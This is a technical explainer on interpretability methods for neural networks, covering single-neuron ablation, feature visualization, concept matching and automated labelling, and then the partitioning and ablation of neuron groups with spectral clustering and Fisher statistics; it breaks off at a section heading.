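# Interpreting groups of neurons automatically with single-neuron methods

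## How single neurons are interpreted, and why groups matter

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through a long series of simple sums. Training on examples sets the coefficients in those sums, called weights, so no programmer decides what any step is for. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards, traditionally by studying single neurons. Newer work applies the same techniques to groups of neurons, without a person inspecting or labelling each group.

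Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through a layer of three neurons that receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron has weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its sum is 0.666. The fixed function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so the activation is also 0.666. The third neuron's sum is −3.018, so its activation is 0. Some methods use the sum, called the pre-ReLU activation, because setting negative sums to zero discards information.

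The definition of a neuron depends on the kind of network. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, a neuron is one filter, or channel. Its output is a map with a value for every position in the image, and researchers average these values when they need a single number. In a language model, a neuron is one of the intermediate values in the feed-forward part of a layer. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of automatic labelling, uses this definition.

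### Removing a neuron

Ablation, or lesioning, measures how much a trained network's performance drops without one neuron. The researcher runs the network on a test set with known answers, then forces the neuron to output zero and runs the test again, without retraining or otherwise changing the network.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ablated (removed) neurons in VGG-16, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each kind, they measured how much this reduced the network's ability to tell that scene from all the others. For ski resorts, the four neurons whose individual removal did the most harm were detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. Those names came from a separate method, concept matching, because ablation shows how much a neuron matters to the network's performance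 but not what the neuron responds to.

### Synthesizing an input

Feature visualization, or activation maximization, needs no dataset. It starts from an image of random noise and computes the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the image, that is, how much the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

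$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $a(x)$ is the activation and $\eta$ is the step size. The output is an image that activates the neuron strongly, but not necessarily the one that activates it most, because this kind of search generally finds only a local maximum (*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, 2025).

Dumitru Erhan proposed the technique in 2009. On a network for handwritten digits, it produced lines and curves for neurons in early layers and whole digits for neurons in late ones. On larger networks, the plain version tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the neuron but doesn't look like anything recognizable. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the essay that established the modern method, describes several remedies: penalizing abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, shifting or rotating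 the image slightly before each step, or searching only among images that a second, generative network can produce. Stronger constraints make the picture look more natural, but they also make it harder to tell what came from the neuron and what came from the constraint. A single picture can also be misleading. One neuron's image suggested the tops of dogs' heads, but when the search had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, which made fur texture a better interpretation. A spoon with a fur-like surface also activated the neuron.

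The method is still used, often on targets other than a single neuron. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that represents activations using a few active features out of many. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximizes the summed activation of several neurons at once.

Such a visualization is weak evidence that the network uses the pattern it displays. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered a network so that its visualizations showed whatever they chose, and this lowered its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In the first two thirds of an unaltered network's layers, they found that the activations for photographs of a class differed from those for the class's synthesized image about as much as from those for photographs of unrelated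 classes. They also found 156 channels in ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that stayed at zero across the entire training set, and the visualizations of such channels looked as meaningful as any others.

### Matching a neuron to a concept

A synthesized picture still needs a person to say what it shows. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, removed that step with a collection of images in which people had already marked colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. The procedure runs the network on every image and finds the threshold that a neuron's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It enlarges the neuron's map to the size of the image, takes the area above the threshold as the neuron's active region, and compares that region with the marked region for each concept. The score is the intersection over union:

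$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the active region of neuron $k$ in image $x$, $L_c(x)$ is the region that people marked as concept $c$, and the sums run over the images. If the active region covers 100 pixels, the concept covers 80 and they share 60, the union is 120 pixels and the score is 0.5. The neuron takes the name of its best-scoring concept, provided that the score exceeds 0.04.

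That threshold is low. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) emphasizes that the best published examples reach an overlap of about 0.30, and that even in the most interpretable network only a small fraction of neurons pass 0.04. But a neuron with low overlap can still be a useful detector, because a coarse activation map can locate an object without tracing its outline. In the VGG-16 study, one neuron had an overlap of only 0.09 with airplanes, yet a simple threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects in a different dataset with 85.6% balanced accuracy. For neurons that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, human raters accepted 71% of the original automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

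Two limits are harder to dismiss. A neuron that responds consistently to something outside the marked vocabulary still scores badly. Overlap is also a correlation, so it doesn't show whether the network uses the neuron. The 2020 study eased both limits by replacing the human markings with a segmentation model, using a list of 1,825 concepts, and ablating neurons to test whether the network uses them.

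### Labelling from the strongest inputs

The fourth method uses no fixed vocabulary. It collects a neuron's top-activating inputs, the dataset examples on which its activation is highest, and looks for what they have in common. People used to do this comparison themselves. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead, and their scheme became the template for later work.

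Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the steps in *Automated Interpretability*. The model under study, GPT-2 XL, processes 50,000 texts. A second language model, the explainer, receives the 20 texts that activate a given neuron most strongly, along with the activations, and writes a short label for the neuron. A third model, the simulator, receives only the label and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token (a word or piece of a word). The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

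Few labels scored well. OpenAI reported a score of at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Broad labels can also get scores that are too high. EleutherAI, a research group that works on automatic labelling, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is wrong, but a simulator that predicts activation on every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation. Even an accurate prediction of a neuron's activations doesn't establish what the neuron does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) therefore separates the claim that a neuron activates on all and only the texts about some concept from the claim that it carries that concept causally, and tests the second by intervening on the neuron. Bills and colleagues had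 proposed a causal score, which replaces the real activations with the simulated ones and measures the change in the model's output, but it took a lot of compute and they relied mostly on the correlation.

Current methods still use an explainer, but much else has changed. Feldhus and Kopf describe scores that need less computation, in which a model only answers yes or no to whether a text would activate the neuron. They also describe a growing use of steering, which means changing activations while the model runs to see whether the output shifts as expected from the label. Much of the labelling has moved from neurons to sparse autoencoder features. For neurons in image models, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) addresses a common error. A neuron for cartons may be labelled "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. The method pairs each top-activating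 image with a similar image that barely activates the neuron, and asks a vision-language model what only the first set contains. If cats appear in both sets, this rules out "cat" and leaves "carton" as the label.

### Why one neuron is often the wrong unit

In the ideal case, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it, a neuron has a high activation at the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and moves the model's output towards or away from blue things when a researcher manipulates it. Many neurons are nothing like this. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts two cases from ResNet-50: one neuron activated on lipstick and wild boars, another on clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are polysemantic. The opposite mismatch also occurs, where one concept draws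 on several neurons. An invented layer of three neurons shows both:

| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wild boar | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clock face | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, each neuron responds to two concepts, and each concept activates two neurons. The top-activating inputs of A are a mixture of lipstick and boars, so no short label fits them. Ablating A impairs recognition of both, but only partly, because B still responds to lipstick and C to boars. However, the summed activation of A and B is 2 for lipstick and 1 for every other concept, so the pair has a clear meaning that neither neuron has alone.

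Real networks similarly spread tasks across neurons. When Bau and colleagues removed the four neurons most important for recognizing ski resorts, accuracy on that class fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 of the layer's 512 neurons lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all scenes barely changed. With only those 20 neurons left in the layer, ski-resort accuracy was 77.7%. Several neurons can also match the same concept, as happened with airplanes and heads in the same network. Net2Vec, a method from 2018, gave further evidence that concepts extend over many filters.

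The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. Single neurons still match concepts better than random combinations do. In the *Network Dissection* experiments, Bau and colleagues replaced the neurons of one layer with random mixtures of them, without losing any information, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%. Work on groups is motivated by the hope that well-chosen combinations are better than single neurons, and there is some evidence for this. In one layer of GPT-2 XL, Bills and colleagues searched for weighted combinations of neurons that a label could predict well, and reached an average score of 0.718, against 0.147 for single neurons. This comparison is biased towards the combinations, because the search optimized that same score. FALCON, an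 earlier labelling method for image models, used groups because only about 20% of single neurons met its criteria for an explanation.

Another option is to split a single neuron's behaviour instead of studying a larger unit. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sorts a neuron's activations into several distinct meanings and refines a description of each. This helps with the neuron that responds to both lipstick and boars, but it doesn't address the second mismatch, because it leaves out the other neurons that share a concept.

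### Too many groups to inspect

At one minute per neuron, a person would need 5,120 hours to look once at every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards. There are far more groups than neurons. A single layer of 512 neurons contains 130,816 pairs, more than 22 million triples and about 4 × 10³⁵ sets of 20. Inspecting groups faster would not be enough, so one procedure has to propose a manageable number of them and another has to score or describe them automatically.

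The second procedure's output should depend on the aim, and the literature pursues three aims that are easy to confuse. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) applied single-neuron methods to groups with no human in the loop, to screen for groups that merit closer study. Their method outputs a score, and they state that it is not designed to identify the sub-task a group performs. A group whose removal ruins accuracy passes this screen, but its function is still unknown.

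Naming a group means labelling what it responds to, as *Network Dissection* and the explainer do for neurons. Even an accurate name can leave the group's function unclear. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and the top-activating inputs would be the same in both cases.

To tell those two apart, a researcher has to explain the neuron's part in the computation, including its effect on what comes after it. *ADAG* (2026), a system for language models, includes this effect in its scoring. Its simulator takes a description of the continuations that a neuron promotes or suppresses and predicts how strongly the neuron affects each one, on a scale from −10 to 10. The system then labels whole groups, with a special notation for those that inhibit. Explaining a neuron's part in the computation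 is the most demanding of the aims and the least settled. In 2025, Feldhus and Kopf still considered it an open problem to describe arbitrary circuits, sets of components that carry out a task together, fully automatically.

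## Dividing a network's neurons into groups

Hod and colleagues grouped neurons by the connections or correlations between them, then asked whether the groups are specialized in networks not trained to be modular. They call a network locally specialized to the extent that parts of it perform comprehensible sub-tasks of its overall task.

In their ideal case, the network needs every sub-task to perform well, and each group carries out only one sub-task, which no other group carries out. Only a person can judge whether a sub-task is comprehensible, so they instead measured two consequences of the ideal case. A group is important if ablating it lowers accuracy, which should happen if it alone performs a necessary sub-task. A group is coherent if its neurons respond to related features of the input, which should happen if it has only one sub-task.

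They studied image classifiers of several sizes. The smallest were multilayer perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, where every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and convolutional networks with three layers of 64 channels. They trained both to recognize the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. They also trained a larger convolutional network, with 13 convolutional layers in the VGG design, to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They trained five copies of each network. In addition, they used published versions of VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

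### From a network to a graph

Each neuron is a node in a graph, and the weight of the edge between two nodes measures how strongly those neurons are associated. The graph includes the input and output neurons for multilayer perceptrons, but only the channels of the convolutional layers for convolutional networks.

One rule for the edges uses the weights. If a weight connects two neurons, its absolute value becomes the edge. Two convolutional channels are connected by a small grid of coefficients, so the rule adds up the absolute values in the grid, a sum known as the L1 norm. Many convolutional networks also rescale their channels between layers, a step called batch normalization. To account for it, Hod and colleagues multiply the weights by

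$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling factor learned in training, $\sigma$ is a running estimate of the standard deviation, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. This rule needs no data and never runs the network, but it only connects neurons in adjacent layers.

The other rule ranks the images of a validation set by each neuron's pre-ReLU activation, correlates the two neurons' rankings and squares the result. This rank correlation, called Spearman correlation, detects any relationship in which one activation consistently rises or consistently falls as the other rises, even if it isn't linear. The rule uses pre-ReLU activations because the size of a negative value may indicate how clearly a feature is absent. For a convolutional channel, it first reduces the activation map to one number by summing the absolute values. This rule can connect any two neurons,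 so the graph is much denser.

For each rule, the researchers built both a single graph for the whole network and a separate graph for each layer and its neighbours. This gave four ways to partition every network.

### The normalized cut

A good partition puts heavy edges inside groups and leaves light ones between them. The normalized cut measures how far a partition falls short of this:

$$\text{normalized cut}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c_1}{v_1}+\frac{c_2}{v_2}+\dots+\frac{c_k}{v_k}\right)$$

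Here $k$ is the number of groups, and $c_i$ is the total weight of the edges between group $i$ and all other neurons. The volume $v_i$ is the sum of the edge weights at each neuron in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once at each end. Without the division by volume, the minimization would often separate one weakly connected neuron from the rest.

In a small example network, neurons a and c are in layer 1, and neurons b and d are in layer 2. The edges ab and cd each have weight 4, and the edges ad and cb each have weight 1. The edge weights at each neuron add up to 5, so any group of two neurons has a volume of 10.

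| Partition | Weight of edges cut | Calculation | Normalized cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, {c, d} | 1 + 1 = 2 | ½ (2/10 + 2/10) | 0.2 |
| {a, d}, {c, b} | 4 + 4 = 8 | ½ (8/10 + 8/10) | 0.8 |
| {a, c}, {b, d} | 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10 | ½ (10/10 + 10/10) | 1 |

If we pick one of the $k$ groups at random, then pick an edge end in it with probability proportional to the edge's weight, the probability that the edge leads out of the group is the normalized cut multiplied by $2/k$. For two groups, this probability equals the normalized cut.

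Checking every partition is impossible for a real network, so Hod and colleagues used spectral clustering, which solves an easier, approximate version of the problem. Let $W$ be the table of edge weights and $D$ a diagonal table with each neuron's total edge weight. The algorithm computes $L = D - W$, called the graph Laplacian, and finds the $k$ solutions of

$$Lu=\lambda Du$$

with the smallest values of $\lambda$. Each solution $u$, an eigenvector, assigns one number to every neuron. The $k$ numbers for a neuron serve as its coordinates, and strongly connected neurons get similar coordinates. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the neurons into $k$ groups of nearby points.

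In the example, the smallest $\lambda$ is 0, and its eigenvector assigns 1 to every neuron. The next is 0.4, and its eigenvector assigns 1 to a and b and −1 to c and d. With $k=2$, neurons a and b therefore have coordinates (1, 1) and c and d have (1, −1), so k-means returns the partition whose objective value is 0.2.

Finally, the procedure cuts each cluster by layer, because layers at different depths tend to represent different things. Hod and colleagues call the pieces subclusters and test them by comparing each one with random groups of the same size from the same layer. But in the example, the cut splits {a, b} and {c, d} into four single neurons, which the procedure doesn't test, so the strong connections that put a and b together no longer appear in the result.

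### What a partition discards

Spectral clustering requires edge weights that are zero or positive, so the rules take absolute values and squares. If the weight from a to b were −4, a would suppress b instead of exciting it, but the graph and the groups would be the same. Ignoring the sign is defensible because two neurons that always move in opposite directions may well respond to the same feature, and Hod and colleagues regard such a pair as highly coherent. But a group can then mix neurons that promote an output with neurons that suppress it, and the list of members doesn't show which are which. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), a study of how language models process rare words, keeps the signs of its correlations and discards only correlations between −0.1 and 0.1.

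A partition also puts each neuron in exactly one group. In the invented layer of the previous section, each pair of the three neurons indicated a different concept. A partition of those neurons can include at most one of the pairs as a group, so at least two of the three concepts have no matching group. Factorization methods, which a later section describes, avoid this by letting groups overlap.

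The groups may also consist mainly of duplicates. Neurons with similar weights and activations tend to end up in the same group, which would look coherent without performing any interesting sub-task. Hod and colleagues offer two arguments against this. First, grouping by correlation should pick up duplicates more readily than grouping by weights, but correlation-based groups didn't reliably score higher. Second, they trained CIFAR-10 networks without the regularization that encourages duplication, and report that groups in these networks were more important and coherent on many measures. The evidence for the second argument is weak, because their appendix gives identical figures for these networks in the ablation and image-synthesis tests, which is almost certainly a copying error.

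### Whether there are groups to find

Spectral clustering returns $k$ groups from any graph, even a random one. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, the forerunner of this work, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) therefore measured how cleanly trained networks divide into groups. They clustered the weight graph with $k=12$, then shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered again, 50 times for most networks and 100 times for ImageNet models. Shuffling changes only how the weights are arranged, so if a network has a lower normalized cut than its shuffled versions, the arrangement of its weights is the reason.

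The ImageNet models, which included VGG-16, VGG-19 and three sizes of ResNet, reliably had lower cuts than 99 of their 100 shuffles. Multilayer perceptrons trained on image classification usually passed the test too, unless their training penalized large weights. The VGG networks for CIFAR-10 generally failed unless the researchers both trained them with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and pruned them by removing most of the weights.

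Even in a network that passes, most of a typical group's connection weight leads outside the group. Filan and colleagues leave out the factor of ½, so their values are twice those given by the formula above. Their pruned perceptrons trained on MNIST with dropout averaged 6.69 for ten groups, compared with 7.42 for the shuffled versions. Dividing by ten gives the probability of leaving a group, which is about 67% in the trained networks and 74% in the shuffled ones.

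The measure can also be misleadingly low. Some networks trained with a penalty on squared weights had cuts near zero because a few neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. The researchers retrained these networks until the value was clearly above zero.

Results are more encouraging on a task where the expected grouping is known. Filan and colleagues squeezed two digits side by side into one image and trained networks to output the last digit of their sum, which rewards processing the two halves separately. The cuts of these networks were further below those of their shuffled versions than was the case for networks trained on two digits of the same class, although they were not lower in absolute terms. Hod and colleagues later clustered the first layer of networks trained on a similar task. Almost every group responded mainly to one half of the image, and random groups showed this preference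 much less clearly.

Having a low cut is still a separate property from having specialized groups. Hod and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with dropout and a weight penalty but no pruning. Filan and colleagues found that networks trained this way were no more clusterable than before training. Yet the weight-based groups in Hod and colleagues' networks included more highly important ones than random selection would produce.

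### What a person still chooses

Researchers have to choose $k$, the number of groups. Hod and colleagues used 16 for the smaller networks and 32 for the ImageNet networks, and repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with 8 and 12. The table gives the results for importance as Fisher statistics, which average the negative logarithm of each group's percentile among random groups. The statistic is about 0.98 by chance and higher when unusually many groups are extreme.

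| How the groups were formed | k = 8 | k = 12 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, whole network | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| Weights, layer by layer | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Correlations, whole network | 1.49 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| Correlations, layer by layer | 1.77 | 1.57 | 1.56 |

The pattern is stable, and Hod and colleagues conclude that their results are generally robust to $k$. Some effect measures are exceptions. These measures describe the average group and equal 1 when it scores the same as its random groups. For groups from whole-network weights, the effect measure for how strongly a synthesized image excites the group fell from 1.01 at $k=8$ to 0.87 at $k=16$. The check also covers only one kind of network.

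Very small values of $k$, the number of groups, are a problem. Filan and colleagues trained 40 pruned perceptrons for each of several values of $k$ and compared every network with 320 shuffles. The number of networks with lower cuts than all their shuffles was 37 with 4 groups, 40 with 7 and 39 with 10. With two groups, no network was significantly more clusterable than its shuffles. They conjecture that any $k$ will work if it is neither too small nor close to the number of neurons.

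The graph can be used to choose the number of groups. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) sorts the values of $\lambda$ and takes the largest gap between neighbouring values as the sharpest change in structure. In the four-neuron example, the values are 0, 0.4, 1.6 and 2. The largest gap comes after the second value, which suggests two groups.

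Other algorithms determine the number of groups automatically, but they rely on other assumptions. The Louvain algorithm looks for groups with more internal connections than a random graph would have. Its standard form assumes that any two nodes could be connected, but in a multilayer perceptron only adjacent layers are connected. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) shows that, as a result, Louvain splits a module that runs through the whole network into several groups, even in networks whose modules are visibly separate.

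The choice of edge rule is harder to assess. Hod and colleagues found no clear overall difference between the scores of weight-based and correlation-based groups. This doesn't establish that the two rules produce similar groups, because two partitions can score equally well and contain quite different groups.

### Partitions of language models

Some indirect evidence from mixture-of-experts models suggests that the rules of Hod and colleagues disagree in language models. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and only a few of them run on each token. *Shape Mutating Expert Compression* (2026) compared how often pairs of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B run together with how similar their weights are. The correlation never exceeded 0.21. It was small for the weights that determine which inputs activate an expert and practically zero for the weights that do the rest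 of its computation. This evidence is indirect because experts are much larger than neurons, and similar weights are not the same as a strong connection.

Even grouping by weights is ambiguous in these models, because a neuron typically has a gate vector that controls how far it switches on, an up vector that reads the input and a down vector that writes to the output. *Dropping Experts, Recombining Neurons* (2025) clusters neurons with similar weights to shrink mixture-of-experts models. Comparing only the up and down vectors worked best, but the starting points of the clusters mattered far more. Choosing them at random lowered the average score on two benchmarks from 63.9 to 48.6.

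Most recent partitions use co-activation instead. In *ExpertWeaver*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) convert an ordinary language model into a mixture of experts. They record how strongly each neuron's gate opens on examples from 42 tasks and set aside the most active neurons in each layer, which they treat as useful for everything. They then sort the remaining neurons into groups of equal size with a version of k-means. Equal sizes suit a mixture of experts, but nothing suggests that a model's sub-tasks need equal numbers of neurons.

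In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) grouped neurons for the purpose of interpretation. They assigned each neuron in three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and each text in a collection to exactly one of $K$ groups. The objective multiplies a measure of how strongly neurons activate on the texts in their own group by a score for balanced group sizes, because maximizing activation alone can produce one huge group and many tiny ones. The algorithm moves each neuron in turn to the group that raises the objective most, does the same with the texts, and repeats until no neuron or text changes group.

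They tried values of $K$ from 5 to 20. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a group for algorithmic programming at $K=10$ was replaced at $K=20$ by narrower ones, such as code analysis and debugging. The choice of $K$ therefore determines how detailed the model's organization appears, and the method offers no reason to prefer one level of detail.

To test the groups, Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a text's category from the average activation of each group. With ten groups in the largest model, the classifier was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 61.4% for groups from spectral clustering and 73.4% for groups from a variant of k-means. Their method was therefore only slightly better than the much simpler k-means variant. The comparison didn't include random groups or involve ablation. It shows that the groups carry information about a text's topic, but not whether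 the model uses them as units.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) provides both of the missing checks. The researchers built a graph whose edges connect neurons of Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly contribute to the same predictions, according to a gradient-based attribution. From 10 million prompts, they kept pairs of neurons that occurred together far more often than expected from their separate frequencies, then divided the graph with Leiden, a successor to Louvain. They counted a group as explaining a new prompt if, in at least one layer, ablating the group changed the prediction substantially and ablating almost everything else did not. Groups of at most 128 neurons explained 10.3% of held-out prompts.

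A smaller run with one million prompts compared ways of choosing which neurons to connect. Groups based on attribution explained 9.9% of prompts. Groups based on the most active neurons explained between 2.5% and 2.7%, slightly less than the 2.9% for groups with shuffled members. Co-activation did poorly, but the test favours attribution because both concern the effect on the next token. The run also didn't test grouping by correlations across a whole dataset, the rule that Hod and colleagues used.

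Leiden also requires choosing a level of detail, through a resolution setting instead of $k$. The best single setting explained only 5.7% of prompts, so Shilov and colleagues pooled the groups from six settings to reach 10.3%. Pooling also lets a neuron appear in more than one group, but within each setting it still belongs to only one. They acknowledge that this can separate neurons that work together.

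## Removing a group and comparing the damage with random groups

A partition doesn't show whether the network depends on a given group of neurons. A researcher can test this by ablating the whole group at once and measuring the damage. *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Casper and colleagues, 2021) is the first version of the study whose partitions the previous section described. It ablates groups in image classifiers by setting every weight into or out of a group's neurons to zero, so that the neurons pass nothing on.

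### Two scores from one ablation

Importance is the drop in accuracy over the whole test set:

$$\text{importance}(c)=\text{accuracy of the intact network}-\text{accuracy without group } c$$

Class range uses the same ablation, but measures the drop separately for the images of each class. If $\Delta_i(c)$ is the drop for class $i$, the score is the largest drop minus the smallest:

$$\text{class range}(c)=\max_i \Delta_i(c)-\min_i \Delta_i(c)$$

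Hod and colleagues use class range as a measure of coherence. If a group matters much more for some classes than for others, its neurons may work together to recognize those classes. Here are three invented groups in a classifier with three equally common classes and 90% accuracy on each:

| Group | Drop for cats | Drop for dogs | Drop for ships | Importance | Class range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
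| P | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Q | 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| R | 90 | 90 | −10 | 56.7 | 100 |

P and Q are equally important, but only Q is tied to a class. The class range can be misleadingly large for a group that isn't tied to one class. Without R, the network classifies every image as a ship, so its accuracy rises to 100% on ships and falls to zero on cats and dogs. R therefore gets the largest possible class range, although the network needs it to tell any of the classes apart.

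### Why the damage from single neurons doesn't add up

Adding up the damage from ablating each neuron separately would be simpler, but the total can be far from the damage that the group causes. The table shows three invented pairs of neurons, with the drop in accuracy in percentage points:

| Pair | Without one neuron | Without the other | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 20 | +20 |
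| Jointly necessary | 20 | 20 | 20 | −20 |
| Independent | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

The redundant neurons might both detect wheels, in which case the next layer manages with either one. The jointly necessary neurons might feed a third neuron that activates only when both of them do, so losing one is as bad as losing both. All three pairs cost 20 points as a group, but the sums of their separate costs are 0, 40 and 20. The last column subtracts the separate costs from the joint cost:

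$$I(i,j)=\Delta(\{i,j\})-\Delta(\{i\})-\Delta(\{j\})$$

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measures the effect of all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons in language models, then applies this formula. Six neurons in each group are those with the strongest measured effects. The other six are chosen from a ranking by a gradient-based estimate, to avoid excluding neurons that have weak effects alone. But the estimate also considers one neuron at a time, so the selection could still miss a perfect backup.

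In trained networks, the damage from removing a group can be smaller or larger than the sum of the damage from removing each member alone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ablates attention heads, which move information between words, rather than neurons. It studies the language model GPT-2 small on sentences where the model has to choose the right one of two names. Three primary heads copy the name, and other heads serve as backups. The intact model prefers the correct name by a margin of 2.57. Ablating the three primary heads together reduces the margin by only 0.28, close to the 0.30 expected from adding their separate effects. Ablating all 11 primary and backup heads reduces it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 expected from adding their separate effects. For a random set of heads of the same size, the combined effect is approximately the sum of the separate effects.

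The joint effect was smaller than the sum in a model of gene activity in single cells. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes a test of 20 pairs of related features, in which the median ratio of joint to summed effect was 0.74 and no pair's joint effect exceeded its sum. The paper calls this redundancy, although the redundant neurons in the table above show the opposite pattern, a joint effect larger than the sum. "Redundancy" can mean either that components back each other up, so that removing them has no effect until the last one is gone, or that each component has an effect that partly overlaps with the others'.

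Shilov and colleagues studied one of their groups in Llama-3.1-8B, six neurons they label "an + vowel". They chose 100 prompts on which the group was both necessary and sufficient for the prediction, then switched off nearly all other neurons in the six layers concerned and tested all 64 subsets of the group. They measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero if the model's predicted probabilities don't change. Removing any single member produced a mean divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, so losing even the strongest neuron had little effect. But removing several members that complement each other could disrupt the prediction substantially. The amount of redundancy varied between groups, with some showing more than this one and some less.

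Ablating parts of a network one at a time can give a biased picture of their contributions, even in a very small network. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) found this in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* by exhaustively ablating the parts of a network that plays an arcade game.

### Nineteen random groups for comparison

An accuracy drop of five points is hard to interpret by itself, because removing a large group generally does more damage than removing a small one, and some layers are more sensitive than others. Hod and colleagues therefore compared each group with 19 random groups. They left out groups of one neuron and groups that fill a whole layer.

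They then ranked the group among the 20 by the damage it does. Rank 1 is the most damaging, and rank $r$ corresponds to the centred percentile

$$p=\frac{r-0.5}{20}$$

The possible values are 0.025, 0.075, 0.125 and so on up to 0.975. If the group is no different from a random one, each of them is equally likely. For a network with $n$ groups, the formula for the Fisher statistic is:

$$F=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

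The value expected by chance is the average over the 20 possible percentiles:

$$\frac{3.69+2.59+2.08+\dots+0.08+0.03}{20}=\frac{19.66}{20}\approx 0.98$$

With infinitely many random groups, this would be exactly 1. The maximum is −ln 0.025 = 3.69, which a network reaches if removing each group does more damage than removing any of its 19 random groups. With 99 random groups instead of 19, the maximum would be 5.30.

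If a fraction $q$ of the groups rank first and the rest behave like random groups, the expected statistic is $3.69q+0.98(1-q)$. A value of 1.50 would then mean that about 19% of the groups are exceptional. But very different sets of percentiles can have the same statistic, because the logarithm gives low percentiles much more influence than high ones. Suppose half the groups have a percentile of 0.025 and half have 0.975:

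$$F=\frac{3.69+0.03}{2}=1.86$$

As many of these groups rank first as rank last, so they show no overall tendency to rank high or low, but the statistic is nearly twice its chance value. If every group ranked near the middle, it would be about 0.69.

Such a split could arise without any specialized groups. In some layers, half the neurons might be strong and half almost disconnected from the rest of the network. If the clustering algorithm separates them, removing the strong group does more damage than removing nearly any random group, because random groups mix strong and weak neurons. Removing the weak group does less. The partition would then reflect neuron strength rather than sub-tasks. Filan's dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), which contains a later version of the study, acknowledges that percentiles concentrated at both ends can raise the statistic.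 It still counts a high value as a positive result, because some groups do stand out from random ones. That is reasonable if the aim is to find groups worth studying, but a high value is weaker evidence that the partition as a whole has captured the network's organization.

### From the statistic to a p value

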